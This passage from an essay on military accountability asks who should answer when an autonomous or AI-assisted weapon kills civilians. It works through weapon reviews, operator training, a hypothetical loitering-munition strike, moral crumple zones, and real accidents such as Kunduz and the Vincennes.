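| Operator | Which faults testers had found in that software version | Which faults the operator had practised catching, and how well |
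| Commander | The conditions attached to the approval | Whether the commander had been taught those conditions |
| Reviewing official | The results and objections on file before the official signed | What evidence the official had that crews were ready |
| Developer | Which faults the company disclosed | Whether its course material left out faults it knew about |
| State | Whether it reviewed the weapon and enforced the conditions | Whether it taught the law and the weapon's limits |

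Those who think existing law is enough can point to this range of duties and argue that states mainly need to enforce them. States will have to rely on existing law for now. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They failed because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

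*Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) observes that states have agreed that machines cannot be held accountable for violations. This agreement does not identify which person should be held accountable.

### One strike under four conditions

Suppose a commander orders a loitering munition to search a valley for armoured vehicles at harvest time, and a sergeant launches it. It attacks a combine harvester and kills three farm workers. The screen had shown the harvester for 20 seconds, during which the sergeant could have called off the attack. Versions of this case differ only in the training and the review, which includes realistic tests. The munition has the same fault in all of them.

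| Condition | Did someone have a clear duty to prevent the harm? | Did that person have the knowledge and control to do so? | Did someone record the facts and act on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, no training | Only the commander's general duty to take precautions | The sergeant could abort, but nobody knew of the fault | No |
| Review only | Yes, because the approval forbids searches over farmland at harvest | Officials knew of the fault, but the commander and sergeant did not | Testers recorded it, but nobody told the crew |
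| Training only | Yes, because the sergeant must reject doubtful targets | The sergeant could abort, but had never learned what a doubtful target looks like | The file shows only that the sergeant passed a course |
| Review and training | Yes, for the commander and the sergeant | Yes, if the course taught the limit and the sergeant had practised aborting | The fault and the warning to the crew are both on file, but someone still has to act on them |

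If the weapon was not reviewed and its operators were not trained, the strongest case is against the commander for using an untested weapon and against the state for allowing it. Proving that the commander was criminally reckless would be difficult because there was no specific warning to ignore.

If the weapon was reviewed but its operators were not trained, investigators should look at the people responsible for it between its testing and its use in the valley. Someone failed to pass on the limit, and someone else let the weapon into service without checking that crews knew about it, so the sergeant has a good defence.

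A sergeant operating the system is most at risk of unfair blame when there has been training but no safety review. The training certificate makes it look as though a qualified person made an avoidable mistake, even though the course could not have covered the system's fault.

With both, the answer depends on what happened in the valley. If the commander knew about the limit and ordered the flight anyway, the case against the commander is strong. If the commander had good reason to think the harvest was over, but the sergeant ignored a plainly visible harvester, the sergeant has more to explain. If the harvester was under a tarpaulin and looked like a tank in a way that competent testers had not foreseen, perhaps nobody deserves punishment, and the remaining question is whether the state should compensate the families.

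The combination therefore narrows the gap but does not close it. It can establish a duty and provide the knowledge needed to meet it, but control depends on the munition's design. If the munition had no abort command, even perfect training would not have given the sergeant control over it.

### When a certificate moves blame onto the operator

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people tend to blame the nearest human for an accident in an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

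Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much water was left, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported that human error was the main cause. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters, and designers had built a control room that made it hard to see the state of the reactor.

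Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had not been watching the road, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's weak safety management and its failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent. An operator who is at fault can still carry more than a fair share of the blame when the company has also failed.

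A military certificate could make it easier to blame the operator, because it gives investigators a signed statement that the operator knew what to do. It can also protect the operator, but only if it is specific enough. For example, a sergeant whose certificate covers only launches in clear air can show that an officer who ordered a launch in fog went beyond it.

Investigators could also show the same recording, at the same speed, to ten other certified operators who have not heard about the accident. If eight of them approve the target, punishing the original operator is unlikely to prevent the next mistake, and the training course or the display needs to change. If only one does, the original operator's conduct deserves more attention. An army could run this test in a day if it has kept the recording.

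Giving a person the final decision does not avoid the problem either. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friends or enemies. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on those marks. An officer who approves targets from a ranked list is in much the same position.

### When approval protects everyone

Reviews can also leave nobody to blame. If the tester followed the test plan, the lawyer relied on the results, the official relied on the lawyer, and the commander stayed within the approved conditions, each can point to someone else's approval. The rule protecting contractors partly establishes this in law, because the government's approval of a design helps shield the company that built it from liability.

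Sometimes this is the right result. If everyone took reasonable care, the death was an accident, and punishing someone just to have a culprit would be unjust. The objection is much stronger when the procedure was poor. Suppose the test plan left out farmland, although everyone expected the weapon to fly over it. Everyone in the chain could then have followed the rules even though the weapon was plainly unfit.

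One remedy is to make a named official responsible for whether the evidence was good enough, not just whether the forms were complete. Champagne and Tonkens go further in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposing that a person of high enough standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would guarantee that somebody answers for the harm, and it might make that person very careful about signing. But a person can agree to take the blame without deserving it, and punishing someone for a fault that nobody could have found is the injustice that Matthias and Sparrow wanted to avoid. It is fairer to hold officials responsible for what they could control: the evidence they demanded, the conditions they set and the doubts they overruled.

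The Australian Army's forum The Cove suggests ways to assign responsibility at the moment of an attack. An operator would read out the recommendation, the software's confidence score, the model's name and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one before authorising the strike. A second officer would have to approve riskier strikes. Afterwards, the unit would record which model it used and how it verified the target. These steps would give investigators evidence of what the commander knew. They would also take time, and a crew that repeats the same script 50 times a day may stop paying attention.

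Militaries that keep such records also need a rule for which events to investigate. Until 2023, Directive 3000.09 defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to attack. The current version refers to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch warns that this could exclude unintended harm around a correctly chosen target, although a Pentagon official said the change was meant to broaden the definition. An army that investigates only attacks on the wrong target may never examine a strike that hit the intended lorry but also killed a family beside it.

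Investigators should not work for anyone whose decisions they are examining. Those who report to the command that ordered a strike can probably judge a sergeant fairly, but they will find it harder to criticise the general who set the pace of attacks or the officials who approved the weapon. Outside investigators would need access to classified files and the power to publish at least a summary of their findings.

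### What has followed real accidents

Public cases show a mixture of consequences, and the most severe have seldom fallen on individuals.

- After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to victims' families. The payment settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, and Washington did not accept legal liability.
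- In 1994, American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The Air Force court-martialled one officer, who had been aboard the radar plane overseeing the area. The court acquitted him.
- After an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. The aircraft's targeting system had pointed the crew to an empty field, and they chose the hospital because it seemed to match a description of the target.
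- After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

The inquiries into the Patriot and USS Gettysburg shootdowns both faulted the crews' training, and the Army and Navy then changed it. The Army's inquiry still recommended reprimanding an individual officer.

The clearest example of records about training leading to a prosecution comes from civil aviation, where messages from Boeing's technical pilots helped prosecutors make their case over 737 Max training. The company's settlement included $500 million for the families of the people killed in the two crashes. A jury acquitted the one pilot who went on trial, which shows how much easier it can be to make an organisation pay than to convict a person.

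None of the military cases involved a weapon that needed the Pentagon's senior review, so they cannot show whether a review file would help investigators. Much of the other evidence is secret, including the review files and the findings on Minab. Commanders may be using such records regularly in closed proceedings, or hardly at all. Either way, as Human Rights Watch points out, people must know about the consequences before they act to be deterred, and other units learn nothing from a secret reprimand.

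In three surveys published in 2019, the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues studied how the public assigns blame. They described a decision about whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound when the strike might kill a child. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Most respondents applied the same standard to all three and said the missile should be launched. But they blamed humans and machines differently, apparently because they pictured the pilot as part of a chain of command.

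If so, higher-level approval may change how people judge whoever carries out a strike. The surveys did not test this for AI that only advises, and they did not vary whether the pilot was certified or the weapon reviewed. Researchers could easily vary both in the story to find out whether certification makes people blame the operator more and whether an official's signature makes them blame everyone less.
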